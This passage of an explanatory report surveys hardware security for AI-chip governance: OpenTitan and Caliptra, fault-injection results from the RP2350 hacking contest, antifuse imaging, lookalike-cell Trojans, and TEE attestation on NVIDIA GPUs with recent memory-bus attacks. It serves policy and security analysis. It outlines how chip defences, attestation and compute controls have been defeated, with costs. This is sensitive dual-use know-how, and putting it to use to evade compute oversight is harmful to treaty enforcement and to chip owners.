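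Control circuits need protection too. A simple lock might store "locked" as 0 and "open" as 1, so flipping one bit would open it. The guidelines recommend using codes that differ in several bits and treating every unused code as invalid. If "locked" is 000111 and "open" is 111000, an attacker has to flip all six bits to open the lock, because flipping only some of them produces an invalid code. However, the software that turns a design into a circuit tends to remove bits that appear redundant, so engineers have to check that the final circuit still has the protection.

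### An error-detecting code, step by step

OpenTitan sends check bits with its data from memory, across the chip's internal connections and into the core's registers. Each 32-bit word has seven check bits, for a total of 39 bits. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In a Hsiao code, a standard arrangement that the guidelines mention, each data bit can belong to exactly three of the seven groups. There are 35 ways to choose three groups out of seven, so each of the 32 data bits can have its own combination.

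The receiving circuit recalculates the seven check bits and looks for mismatches:

- One flipped data bit causes three mismatches, and their combination identifies the bit. One flipped check bit causes a single mismatch. The circuit can correct either error.
- Two flipped bits always cause an even number of mismatches, and at least two. The circuit can detect the error but can't tell which bits to correct.
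- Three flipped bits cause an odd number of mismatches, so the circuit again detects an error. If it tries to correct the word, though, it may mistake the pattern for a single flip and change a fourth bit.
- Four flipped bits can cancel out. If they are one data bit and the three check bits that cover it, there are no mismatches at all.

A circuit that only detects errors therefore catches any change of up to three bits. Ibex uses the code this way for its registers, raising an alert without attempting a correction. This is safer against an attacker, because a wrong correction could complete a change the attacker had only partly made.

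The code is much weaker against larger changes. Of the 2³⁹ possible patterns, 2³² are valid, so a disturbance that replaced a word with random bits would escape detection one time in 128. An attacker who could make 89 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The groups are public, so an attacker who can choose which bits to change can work out which three check bits to flip along with a data bit to avoid being detected, even without knowing what the word contains. An attacker who can write whole words can calculate the correct check bits for each one. OpenTitan's guidelines therefore say that these codes do not provide true integrity and that designers need a hash to prevent forgery. The hash must use a secret key or be stored where the attacker can't write, because otherwise the attacker could recalculate it too. Some trusted execution environments protect their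 memory with a keyed check.

Scrambling stores data in a disguised form, so an attacker who reaches the memory cells can't easily read the data or choose a useful change. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists scrambling among the defences of the Ibex core's instruction cache, which holds recently used instructions. Ibex also combines each cached word with its address, so the check bits should not match if the cache returns a valid word from the wrong address.

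### From an alert to a reset

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes the alert handler, a circuit that collects 64 different alerts from around the chip. Software assigns each alert to one of four classes and can lock the settings. The response to an alert then proceeds in stages:

1. The handler interrupts the processor and adds one to the count for that class.
2. If the count exceeds a limit, or the processor fails to deal with the interrupt in time, escalation begins. This covers the case in which an attacker has already taken over the processor.
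3. Up to four phases follow, each with its own delay. The chip's designer decides what each one does. Examples include lowering the software's privileges, wiping secrets and resetting the chip.

In one documented example, the first three phases last 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 cycles. At 100 MHz, the fourth phase would begin after about 1.1 milliseconds, and an intruder could prevent it by cutting the power before then. A phase can be as short as one cycle, so a guarantee processor could start wiping its keys almost immediately after a breach of its enclosure. Its designers would also need to lock the settings, because software can otherwise cancel an escalation.

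The handler also checks its own wiring. Each signal travels on two wires with opposite values, and matching values raise an alert. The handler tests the lines at random intervals of a few microseconds. If these tests stop for too long, the circuits that carry out the responses act on their own. Isolating OpenTitan's alert handler would therefore trigger the response, whereas Cisco's router kept running when an attacker blocked the reset signal.

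A saboteur could also exploit this sensitivity to stop an accelerator by causing false alarms. Designers sometimes add a fuse that permanently turns off a faulty sensor, but according to the guidelines, an attacker might also use the fuse to turn off a sensor.

### Testing the design under attack

Google reports that the project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, covering over 90% of the design's code and functions. These tests show whether the chip works when nobody interferes with it. *SYNFI* examined how parts of OpenTitan would behave under deliberate interference. Its tool makes two copies of a circuit and changes one or more gates in one copy. It then turns the pair into a logical formula, and a solver determines whether the change can alter the output without raising an alarm.

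The researchers found serious weaknesses in the AES encryption block. A single fault, for example in the counter that tracks encryption rounds, could break the block's security. They designed protections, retested the block and contributed the changes to OpenTitan. They also verified that the faults they modelled could not move a chip from its production state to a debugging state meant for returned devices. This result is useful because Wiersma and Pareja's attack on car chips targeted debugging access.

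Most of the researchers worked for Google or lowRISC, so *SYNFI* is not an independent evaluation. It analysed selected circuits before manufacture, and a real laser or voltage glitch may have effects that the model leaves out. But the tool and the design are public, so a sceptical government could repeat the analysis or extend it to other parts of the chip. It would need the manufacturer's cooperation to do this with a closed chip.

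### Production and related designs

The partners began work in 2018. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced the first production run in February 2025, and the chip was on sale in Chromebooks by March 2026. At that time, Google expected to start using it in its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second generation with more post-quantum methods, for attestation as well as secure boot.

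The Chromebook version is a separate chip, but engineers can also build the design into a larger chip. OpenTitan's *Since 2018* records that Rivos, a chip company, finished designing an integrated version called Darjeeling and sent it for manufacture in October 2025. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) announced a smaller version for wearable and connected devices.

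OpenTitan is a real product, but securing a laptop is much easier than enforcing a treaty, because laptop owners usually want the security chip to work.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is a root-of-trust block for the large chips in data centres, including processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022. Other companies now sell compatible products, such as the Rambus design described in Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs*. Google says engineers are adapting some of OpenTitan's circuits for Caliptra.

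Caliptra mainly establishes a chip's identity and attests to its firmware. It records a hash of each piece of firmware and signs the record with a key unique to the device. It relies on the surrounding chip for more than the standalone OpenTitan does, including the fuses that store its secrets. CHIPS Alliance's *Dual-Core Lockstep (DCLS)* describes lockstep as a requirement of Caliptra 2.0, to be added to the processor core as an option that is off by default.

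Caliptra is attractive for flexHEG because it is a block on the accelerator die, which makes it hard to remove, and because NVIDIA already supports the project. But neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan measures what an accelerator computes. A signed record of the firmware can show, for example, that an approved operation counter was running, but someone still has to build the counter and enable it to stop the chip.

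### Does the finished chip match the published design?

OpenTitan's published design describes the chip's logic. To manufacture the chip, engineers convert this description into a layout of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits from the factory's library. Factories usually keep the details of these cells confidential, so outsiders can't fully reconstruct what the finished chip should look like. A treaty auditor would need the layout as well as the public code, and a way to compare the layout with real chips.

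The usual way is to remove layers from a sample chip and photograph it with an electron microscope. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested how well this works by comparing images of standard cells from four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology. In the 28-nanometre cell library, they found five pairs of cells that did different things but had the same visible pattern of contacts. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each had one such pair. In many of the pairs, the two cells had opposite functions, such as passing a signal on unchanged and inverting it.

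The researchers then used lookalike cells to put a Trojan into layouts of Ibex. They swapped three cells in a 65-nanometre version and two in a 28-nanometre version. After the swaps, the circuit that checks whether software may perform a privileged operation always allowed it. On a real chip, any program could then read protected keys or get around secure boot. The researchers did not manufacture the altered layouts, but existing images of the cells indicated that the same kind of inspection would miss the swaps.

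Because the Trojan is always active, it would be easy to find by running an ordinary program and checking whether the chip refuses it privileged access. A version that waited for a secret trigger would need considerably more swaps. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend identifying the lookalike pairs beforehand and avoiding them in the layout, which is cheap. More sensitive imaging might tell the cells apart, but applying it to a whole chip would be expensive.

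Destructive inspection can also be used only on a sample of the chips. If the factory alters its production masks, every chip has the Trojan and a single sample may be enough to find it. But if someone swaps a few good chips for bad ones on the way to a data centre, a handful of samples will probably miss them. Checking every chip requires a non-destructive method.

### What infrared light can show

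In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang proposed a cheap way to inspect a chip after assembly. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera without its infrared filter can record some of this light. Light shone through the back of the chip reflects off the lowest layer of metal, so the camera records the circuit from behind. The package must leave the back of the silicon exposed, as many common types do.

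| Method | What it can see | Effect on the chip | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | Features of roughly 1–2 microns, such as memory blocks | None | Single gates and changes in doping |
| Electron microscope | Individual gates | Destroys the sample | Lookalike cells and, in ordinary images, changes in doping |
| High-energy X-rays | Patterns of transistors | None, but the chip must travel to a particle accelerator | Changes in doping |

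A factory can alter a transistor's behaviour without changing its shape by changing its doping, the treatment that gives silicon its electrical properties. Huang suggests combining infrared images with a self-test that depends on much of the chip's internal state. A Trojan might fake the correct answers, but the extra circuitry it needed would be large enough to see. He estimates that in a 28-nanometre chip, a few additional bits would change several square microns.

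Huang has since helped to produce a chip suited to this kind of inspection, with a package that exposes the silicon to infrared light. *Baochip-1x* (Posch, 2026) describes it as a mostly open 22-nanometre chip, based heavily on the processor that Huang's earlier Precursor device ran on an FPGA.

In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026), Huang asked whether a manufacturer could hide extra memory in the Baochip-1x. Without inspection, a few kilobytes would be easy to hide, because they would barely affect the chip's size or power use and could stay inactive until software sent a secret sequence. Any additional memory block would be obvious in infrared images, and the number of blocks in the Baochip-1x matches its source code. But a factory might still be able to hide an extra row, or a few dozen bytes, by modifying an existing block.

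A few dozen bytes can hold a copy of a 256-bit secret key, which takes up only 32 bytes. Huang argues that the attack would still be difficult, because it also needs hidden logic to fill the extra memory and read it out, and he considers it not worth the effort. This is reasonable for a chip that protects one person's secrets, but a state might think differently if the same change compromised every AI accelerator in a rival country.

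An enforcement device also makes inspection harder. Huang developed his method for owners who want to check their own chips without trusting any vendor, but a tamper-responsive enclosure would block the camera's view. Inspectors would have to photograph each security chip before it was enclosed and then watch the sealing to make sure nobody swapped the chip.

### Are FPGAs easier to audit?

Petrie and colleagues suggested that an FPGA might be easier to audit because of its uniform structure and public configuration. The Ibex Trojan supports part of their argument. The researchers needed to swap only two or three cells because they knew exactly which gates implemented the privilege decision, which the maker of an FPGA would not have known.

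The designers of an open fixed chip can publish the logic that loads software, stores keys and checks signatures, whereas FPGA companies generally keep the equivalent circuits secret. The Starbleed vulnerability came from those circuits. A chip like OpenTitan therefore offers better protection against mistakes in the circuits that decide which rules to load, while an FPGA offers better protection against a factory that wants to alter the checking rules. Both kinds of chip still need to be inspected after manufacture.

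The Baochip-1x is only partly open. Huang writes on his blog, bunniestudios, that every part of the chip that can compute on data is open to inspection, while the internal connections, USB circuitry and analogue parts remain closed. He compares the closed parts to wires, whose outputs should match their inputs, but concedes that he can't rule out a backdoor in them.

### The price of a fixed chip

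Google and its partners took about seven years to get from starting OpenTitan to making production chips. The project has had more than 275 contributors, and even 20 engineers working full-time for seven years would amount to 140 person-years. A guarantee processor could reuse much of this work, and Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 to 40 person-years is plausible only if it does.

Manufacturing also has a high upfront cost. In an earlier post, bunniestudios put the cost of preparing one 22-nanometre security chip for production at upwards of $20 million. Spread over a million AI accelerators, that would be $20 each, a small fraction of an accelerator's price. The Baochip-1x avoided most of this cost by using spare space on another company's chip.

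Mistakes are a bigger problem than the initial cost. Engineers can replace the firmware that runs after OpenTitan's ROM, but fixing a flaw in the ROM or the circuit requires a new version of the chip. The AES weaknesses would have required one if *SYNFI* had found them after manufacture. Firmware can sometimes avoid the faulty part, but if it can't, inspectors might have to open the enclosures of hundreds of thousands of accelerators to replace the chip.

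The security of a chip with a fixed circuit also depends on the factory that makes it. Nuvoton, the Taiwanese company that produces the Chromebook version, has factories in Taiwan and Singapore, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025). A government that distrusts the supplier can't change the circuit after manufacture, as it could with an FPGA, but it can have the chip made elsewhere because the design is open. Rival states could each choose a factory for one of several voting processors, though this would require preparing and inspecting a separate version for each factory.

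Publishing a chip's source code may even lower its score in a security certification. As Huang understands Common Criteria, an international certification standard, evaluators give a chip a better score if its flaws are harder to find. This would be a poor way to score an enforcement co-processor, because a state that helped design the chip would already know its secrets, while the other parties to the treaty would be unable to check it.

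## The RP2350 hacking challenge

Chip makers rarely publish how their defences perform under attack. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of cheap computers, did so for the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip). It launched the chip in August 2024 and sells it for about a dollar. The company published the chip's start-up code, described its defences against fault injection, and offered money to anyone who could get past them. The attackers used voltage glitches, magnetic pulses and lasers on finished chips, whereas *SYNFI* had modelled faults in OpenTitan's circuit design.

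### The declared defences

With secure boot turned on, the RP2350 runs only signed firmware. Slides by Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, list the features that support this check:

- Glitch detectors. Four circuits look for the timing errors that a disturbed voltage or clock causes, and reset the chip when they find one.
- A redundancy coprocessor. The start-up code uses it to compare duplicate values and to confirm that steps ran in the right order. If something doesn't match, the chip halts.
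- Random delays. The coprocessor also adds pauses of unpredictable length, which makes it harder to time a fault.
- Antifuse memory. An antifuse is a memory cell with a thin insulating layer. A high voltage breaks the layer down permanently, which changes a 0 to a 1. The RP2350 keeps its keys and security settings in antifuses.

The chip also stores several copies of its most important settings. It treats a critical setting as on if at least three of its eight copies are on, and uses the majority value of three copies to determine whether a section of memory is locked.

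### The contest and its results

Raspberry Pi opened the contest with the security company Hextree at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. Entrants had to read a 128-bit secret from the antifuse memory of a locked chip, with debugging permanently disabled and the glitch detectors set to their highest sensitivity. Hextree supplied a test board that made the power and clock lines easy to reach.

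Raspberry Pi offered a $10,000 prize for the first month. Nobody won, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. On 14 January 2025 it announced four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each, according to its *Security through transparency*. Hextree found a fifth attack in a separate evaluation that Raspberry Pi had commissioned.

| Attacker | What failed | Access and equipment | Estimated cost |
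|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | A test for power faults in the antifuse memory | Modified chip, voltage-glitching equipment | Well under $1,000 |
| Marius Muench | A check on restart commands, which let unsigned code run | Voltage-glitching equipment | Relatively inexpensive |
| Kévin Courdesses | The signature check, which examined the wrong data | Back of the chip ground away, home-built laser system | Under €1,000 |
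| IOActive, a security company | The secrecy of the antifuses (in part) | Chip dismantled, focused ion beam | $400–600 an hour for several days |
| Hextree | The lock on the secret | Electromagnetic pulse equipment | No published estimate |

The cost estimates come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Keysight sells security testing, so it has some interest in showing that attacks are cheap. The estimates also leave out the attackers' time, and Muench described his entry as a project of several months. But later attackers can skip much of that work. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025), Courdesses's own account, includes the files needed to manufacture his laser system.

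All five attacks required physical access. Nobody won with software alone, although the start-up code was public. This is encouraging for an enforcement co-processor, because a software attack could spread across a fleet at almost no cost per device. But the evidence is limited, because the contest lasted less than five months and the prize was tiny compared with what a state would spend to remove the restrictions on its AI chips.

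### Disturbances the detectors missed

Hextree found that the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to make an attack feasible with some effort. One gap was that the designers had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, but the start-up code that Muench attacked runs from a slower one.

The detectors also left a gap in coverage because each one measures conditions at one place on the chip. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil can disturb a different area, and a laser can target an even smaller one. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* questions whether four detectors could ever protect a chip against such localised faults. More detectors would help, but designers would also have to test them against each type of disturbance and in every operating mode, including start-up and recovery.

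When a detector raises an alarm, the RP2350 resets, so an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Wiping the chip's keys after ten alarms would limit the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and a 50% chance of setting off a detector, the attacker would get about 20 attempts and a total chance of success of about 2%. But as with OpenTitan's alerts, someone could then trigger false alarms to sabotage the accelerator, and here the damage would be permanent.

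### When one fault defeats two checks

The start-up code often repeats its checks so that skipping one is not enough. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker needs a separate fault for each check. Suppose a well-timed fault skips a check 1% of the time and the attacker can make ten attempts per second.

| Defence | Chance per attempt | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 100 | 10 seconds |
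| Two checks that need separate faults | 1 in 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| The same two checks, each at one of 100 random moments | 1 in 100 million | 116 days |

Random delays therefore add far more protection than the second check, but only while the attacker can't tell how long they are. Hextree found that the RP2350's delays could be measured through a side channel. An attacker who could measure each delay in time to respond would again need 17 minutes instead of 116 days.

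A fault outside the checks can defeat both. In the code that Muench attacked, one function checked each restart command and then passed it to another function, which assumed that the command was safe. Skipping a single instruction in the second function was enough to defeat the checks. Courdesses's fault made the chip check a genuine, signed piece of firmware and then run a different one. Repeating the signature check on the same data would not have stopped this attack, because the genuine firmware would have passed again.

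A second check should therefore fetch its data independently and examine the code as late as possible before the chip runs it. Even then, an attacker may manage to cause two faults. The code that Hextree attacked calculated each memory lock twice and compared the results, but Hextree could fairly reliably produce two precisely timed faults that left the secret unlocked.

Engineers also have to examine the final machine code. Raspberry Pi attributes the success of Muench's attack partly to the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, arranging instructions in an unlucky way. Such accidents are common. In its simulations, Keysight often finds that as few as 20 lines of code contain about 20 places where a fault would help an attacker.

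Cullen's attack exposed a different kind of mistake, a poorly chosen test value. To detect power faults, the chip reads a known value from the antifuse memory close to each important setting. But a fault could make the memory return this test value instead of the settings, and the chip treated it as permission to debug. A test value that meant "locked" would have been safer.

Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults, and the cost of laser attacks.

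### Reading the antifuses

Some proposals for AI chips would use antifuses to store secret keys or to disable a chip permanently. Engineers have favoured antifuses for secrets because a cell whose insulation has broken down looks the same as an intact one under an ordinary electron microscope. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at IOActive (2025) showed in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that an ion beam can reveal the difference. The beam leaves an electric charge on the exposed circuit, and the charge drains away through the broken-down cells, so they look brighter in the image.

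The method does not yet recover every bit. The cells share electrical contacts in pairs, so the image shows only whether at least one cell in a pair holds a 1. How much this reveals depends on what the designer stored:

- If one cell in each pair is blank, the image reveals the other cell exactly, and the attacker can read the whole key.
- If a random 128-bit key fills both cells of 64 pairs, about 16 pairs will look dark, so the attacker knows that both of their bits are 0. The other 48 have three possible values each. That leaves about 8 × 10²² possible keys, compared with 3.4 × 10³⁸ before.
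- If every pair holds one 0 and one 1, all the pairs look alike and the image reveals nothing about the key.

Raspberry Pi recommends the last arrangement. It also suggests storing a much larger block of data and computing the key from a hash of it, so that an attacker who learns to read the cells separately would still have to recover the entire block. IOActive tried once to separate the pairs and failed, but had no time to try again.

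Zonenberg and colleagues argue that no design can prevent this kind of imaging. Their preferred remedy is to encrypt the antifuses' contents with a key built into the chip's wiring, so that an attacker would have to reconstruct the key from many logic gates. That would be slow, but if every chip had the same wiring, an attacker would have to do it only once.

They describe the cost as a few thousand dollars of ion-beam time, but three eight-hour days at Keysight's hourly rates would cost between $9,600 and $14,400. Either amount is small compared with the value of a key that unlocks a whole fleet. If each device has its own key, the attacker has to pay again and destroy another chip for each one. An owner might still find it worthwhile to sacrifice one accelerator and use its key to sign false reports in its name.

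Reading an antifuse doesn't change it, so this attack would not by itself revive a disabled chip. Cullen's attack is more worrying because it revived processor cores that the settings had permanently disabled. It did so by changing what the chip read from the antifuses, without altering the antifuses themselves. A permanent mark in memory therefore disables a chip only if the circuit that reads the mark also resists faults.

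### The repaired chip

At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi released a new version of the chip, A4. The company replaced the start-up code and strengthened the circuitry around the antifuse memory by changing only some of the wiring layers. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, these changes fixed the flaws behind the three winning fault attacks and Hextree's attack, but not the antifuse weakness.

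Raspberry Pi repaired the design about six and a half months after the results were announced, which is quick for hardware. The repair didn't protect chips already in use, and by then the company had sold more than half a million of its own RP2350 boards. Owners of the older chips could block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by turning off certain start-up functions, though blocking Hextree's meant losing firmware updates over USB. Raspberry Pi had no remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's attack on those chips.

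In September 2026, researchers at the hardware-wallet company Ledger recovered a secret from an A4 chip that they had locked according to the contest's rules. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) explains that a register can override the chip's permanent ban on debugging. The researchers located the register by the faint light its transistors gave off, then changed two of its bits with a laser. The attack succeeded even though the chip's detectors were at maximum sensitivity. The stored copies of the debug setting didn't prevent it because the register overrides them.

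The attack required destructive preparation and about $250,000 of equipment. That is far more than the voltage attacks on the first version cost, so the repairs probably made the chip harder to break. But an attacker could spend less than Ledger did, because Ledger used some of the equipment to find the register, and nobody has to repeat that search now that Ledger has described the attack.

Raspberry Pi launched a second contest along with the A4 chip, offering $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the AES software that decrypts firmware at start-up. The software splits each sensitive value into random parts, so that no single part reveals it, and shuffles the order of its operations. After almost six months nobody had won. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* announced that the company would turn off the shuffling to make the task easier, and eventually extended the deadline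 to 31 October 2026. In its own tests, the company could distinguish a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not narrow down an ordinary key much. These results are mildly encouraging, though the first contest also had no winner after a month and later had four winners.

### How far the results apply to AI chips

TSMC makes the RP2350 with a 40-nanometre process, whereas AI accelerators use much finer ones. A laser spot about a micrometre wide would cover many more transistors on an accelerator, so it would be harder to change one bit without disturbing its neighbours. IOActive expected its method to work on other antifuse memories but had not tested it on any other design or process. The difference in process matters most for a co-processor on the accelerator die, because a separate security chip could use an older process closer to the RP2350's.

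The RP2350 also had no enclosure. The attackers had to reach its power supply, hold a coil against the chip or expose the silicon. On a flexHEG device, they would first have to get through the tamper protection.

Even an enforcement co-processor that cost far more than a dollar might not withstand a laser. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes how the same company defeated the password protection on a rival's wallet card. The card's chip was certified to EAL6+, near the top of the Common Criteria scale, but its fault detection did not detect the laser pulse. In Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, the researchers used a laser to run their own firmware on the chip, but did not get past the separate hardware that protects its secrets. Protecting the secrets would be a success for a wallet, but in an enforcement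 co-processor, unauthorised firmware could be enough to switch off the rules.

Contestants had to extract one secret from one chip, while a state that wants to break a compute limit may have to unlock thousands of accelerators and keep them unlocked. Laser attacks scale poorly because someone has to expose and align each chip. Voltage attacks are easier to automate. Keysight points out that they would suit a modchip, a small add-on circuit that injects the fault by itself and typically costs less than $100. Modchips for 100,000 accelerators would cost up to $10 million, plus the labour of opening each enclosure and fitting one. If an accelerator costs $30,000, the modchips would add about a third of 1% to the price of the fleet.

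## Trusted execution environments and NVIDIA's confidential computing

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets people run software on someone else's computer while preventing the computer's owner from reading or altering that software. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, and NVIDIA has built it into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. An enforcement co-processor would similarly need to protect its checking software from the owner and prove to outsiders that the software is running. NVIDIA's system already does both on AI accelerators, though for a different purpose.

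### How a TEE isolates and attests

Intel's older TEE, SGX, isolates a single program from the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software a cloud operator uses to run its customers' virtual machines. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has. In TDX, trusted firmware also controls which memory belongs to which virtual machine. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that TDX aims to leave a hostile host as little as possible to attack.

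Attestation starts with a secret that the manufacturer stores in fuses on the chip. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual chain of keys. At start-up, the chip's root of trust derives an identity key from the secret, and the identity key certifies a second key that signs attestation reports. The manufacturer certifies the identity key, so outsiders can check that a report came from a genuine chip.

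The report contains a hash of the software that the TEE loaded. A remote party compares this with the hash of the software it approved, and any change to the software produces a mismatch. The remote party can also send a random number for the chip to include in the report, which stops the operator from reusing an old report.

### An attested job on an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a TEE in the host's main processor. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on patient records in a rented data centre. The job runs as follows:

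1. The hospital's software starts in a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protects from the operator.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, negotiates a shared secret with one of the GPU's own management processors. Both sides derive session keys from it, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains.
3. The GPU signs an attestation report with a key that it derives from identities embedded in the silicon. The main processor signs a separate report on the virtual machine.
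4. The hospital checks both reports, or asks an attestation service to do so. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after this check succeeds.
5. The hospital sends the key that decrypts the patient records.
6. The virtual machine encrypts its data and commands and places them in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU decrypts them and stores the data in a protected part of its own memory. Results return the same way.

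The operator can see that encrypted traffic is passing between the processor and the GPU, but can't read it or change it unnoticed.

Large training runs need many GPUs that exchange data with each other. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its NVLink connections to other GPUs, so protected traffic between GPUs has to pass through the host. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink, which lets one confidential job use several GPUs directly. The same encryption circuits could help limit cluster size if an outside authority controlled the keys, but in NVIDIA's system the customer's job sets up the keys.

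### Three places to put the trust

NVIDIA's arrangement is one of several. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, classifies 51 designs by where they put the components that control the accelerator's protected work.

| Placement | What controls the protected work | Designs | Example | Consequence for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Trusted software or firmware on the main processor | 16 | ACAI, for Arm processors | Easy to update, but an owner could move the accelerator to another host |
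| Accelerator | A controller on the accelerator, its board or its data link | 31 | NVIDIA H100 | A controller on the chip stays with it |
| Mixed | Both, using a shared protocol | 4 | Intel TDX Connect | The makers of both chips must cooperate |

Most of these designs still rely partly on a TEE in the main processor, and so does the H100. Wang and colleagues warn that combined attestation then requires everyone to fully trust the processor's manufacturer. A government might accept that from a domestic supplier, but a rival state would have to trust an American company to say which chips are genuine.

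Attestation is also rarer than isolation. Of the 44 accelerator devices that the surveyed designs used, 34 had no attestation. The survey found that only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had a complete mechanism. AMD plans to add an open-source root of trust, such as Caliptra, to future GPUs.

### Graphcore's version on the accelerator

Graphcore, a British chip company, makes accelerators called IPUs. It worked with Microsoft to add experimental extensions, named ITX, to its GC200 chip, which went to the factory in 2020. ITX is a useful model for enforcement because it can protect a training job even if the host's processor is untrusted.

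A separate security chip on the circuit board acts as the root of trust. It gives each device an identity, signs attestation reports, and manages protected jobs from launch to termination. Encryption circuits on the IPU protect traffic to and from the host at up to 32 gigabytes per second. The extensions took up less than 1% of the accelerator's area and slowed standard training jobs by less than 5% on a development board. The area figure is below the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable for flexHEG, but it excludes the security chip.

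TEEs can slow computation far more when the processor and the accelerator protect memory in blocks of different sizes and have to convert between them. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of nine language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, the conversion added 48–73% to start-up time and 40–45% to text generation time.

The IPU also makes attestation more informative. Its compiler decides in advance how the program will use every core and move every piece of data, so the program file defines the whole computation. Vaswani and colleagues contrast this with GPUs, where software on the host directs the work during the run. A hash of an IPU program therefore reveals much more about a training run than a hash of a GPU's firmware. Wang and colleagues note that in designs that authenticate GPU commands one at a time, a malicious host could insert or reorder commands because nothing verifies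 the whole sequence.

However, the prototype's security chip was separate from the accelerator, and traffic between IPUs was not encrypted, so an attacker could physically tap either connection. Under Graphcore's design, later chips could fix both weaknesses by having the root of trust on the accelerator and encryption circuits on the links.

### Why proof is not enforcement

A TEE protects a workload from the machine's operator, whereas an enforcement co-processor has to restrict what the operator can do. According to Google's security review of TDX, availability is not one of the system's goals, because the host can refuse to run a protected virtual machine. An owner who dislikes the rules could likewise refuse to use the TEE and train the model outside it. NVIDIA's confidential mode is a setting that the GPU can keep in rewritable memory, and the GPU works without it.

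Even inside the TEE, a matching hash only shows that the approved software was loaded. The same training program might accept any dataset or any partially trained model. To prove that a run stayed under a compute cap, the approved software would have to count operations and check where the starting weights came from. These checks have to run inside the TEE because it hides the job from both the operator and the regulator.

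An outside party can give the owner a strong reason to use the TEE by withholding something the owner needs. For example, a developer that lets a cloud company run its model can encrypt the weights and send the key only to machines with acceptable attestation reports. This method doesn't restrain a developer that trains its own model on its own machines, because it already has the code, data and weights.

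A regulator could use licences to restrain such a developer only if the accelerator stops working without one. O'Gara and colleagues describe metered licences, which would let the regulator compare each chip's meter reading with its attested jobs before renewing the licence. If the meter showed 10²² operations and the attested jobs accounted for 6 × 10²¹, 40% of the work would be unexplained. The owner could still hide work until the next renewal, so short licences would be safer.

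This combination uses a TEE for evidence and a separate mechanism for enforcement. The evidence is only useful if the owner can't forge it.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers announced three attacks on the TEEs in server processors, and a fourth followed in September 2026. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker places between the processor and its memory.

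| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers reached | Protection that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | Integrity and freshness |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | A small student budget | Key that signs SGX attestation reports | Randomness |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys and secrets from AMD virtual machines | Randomness |
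| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Protected memory and false attestation on Intel TDX | Freshness |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it. The Battering RAM researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say their device behaves normally at first and can later switch to redirecting memory accesses. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says the attack leaves no trace and that software can't easily fix the flaw. The same team announced a different memory attack in 2024, and Intel and AMD then issued software fixes.

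TEE.fail matters most for AI chips, because it works on current servers and undermines GPU attestation. In their summary, *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which the owner of a data centre already has.

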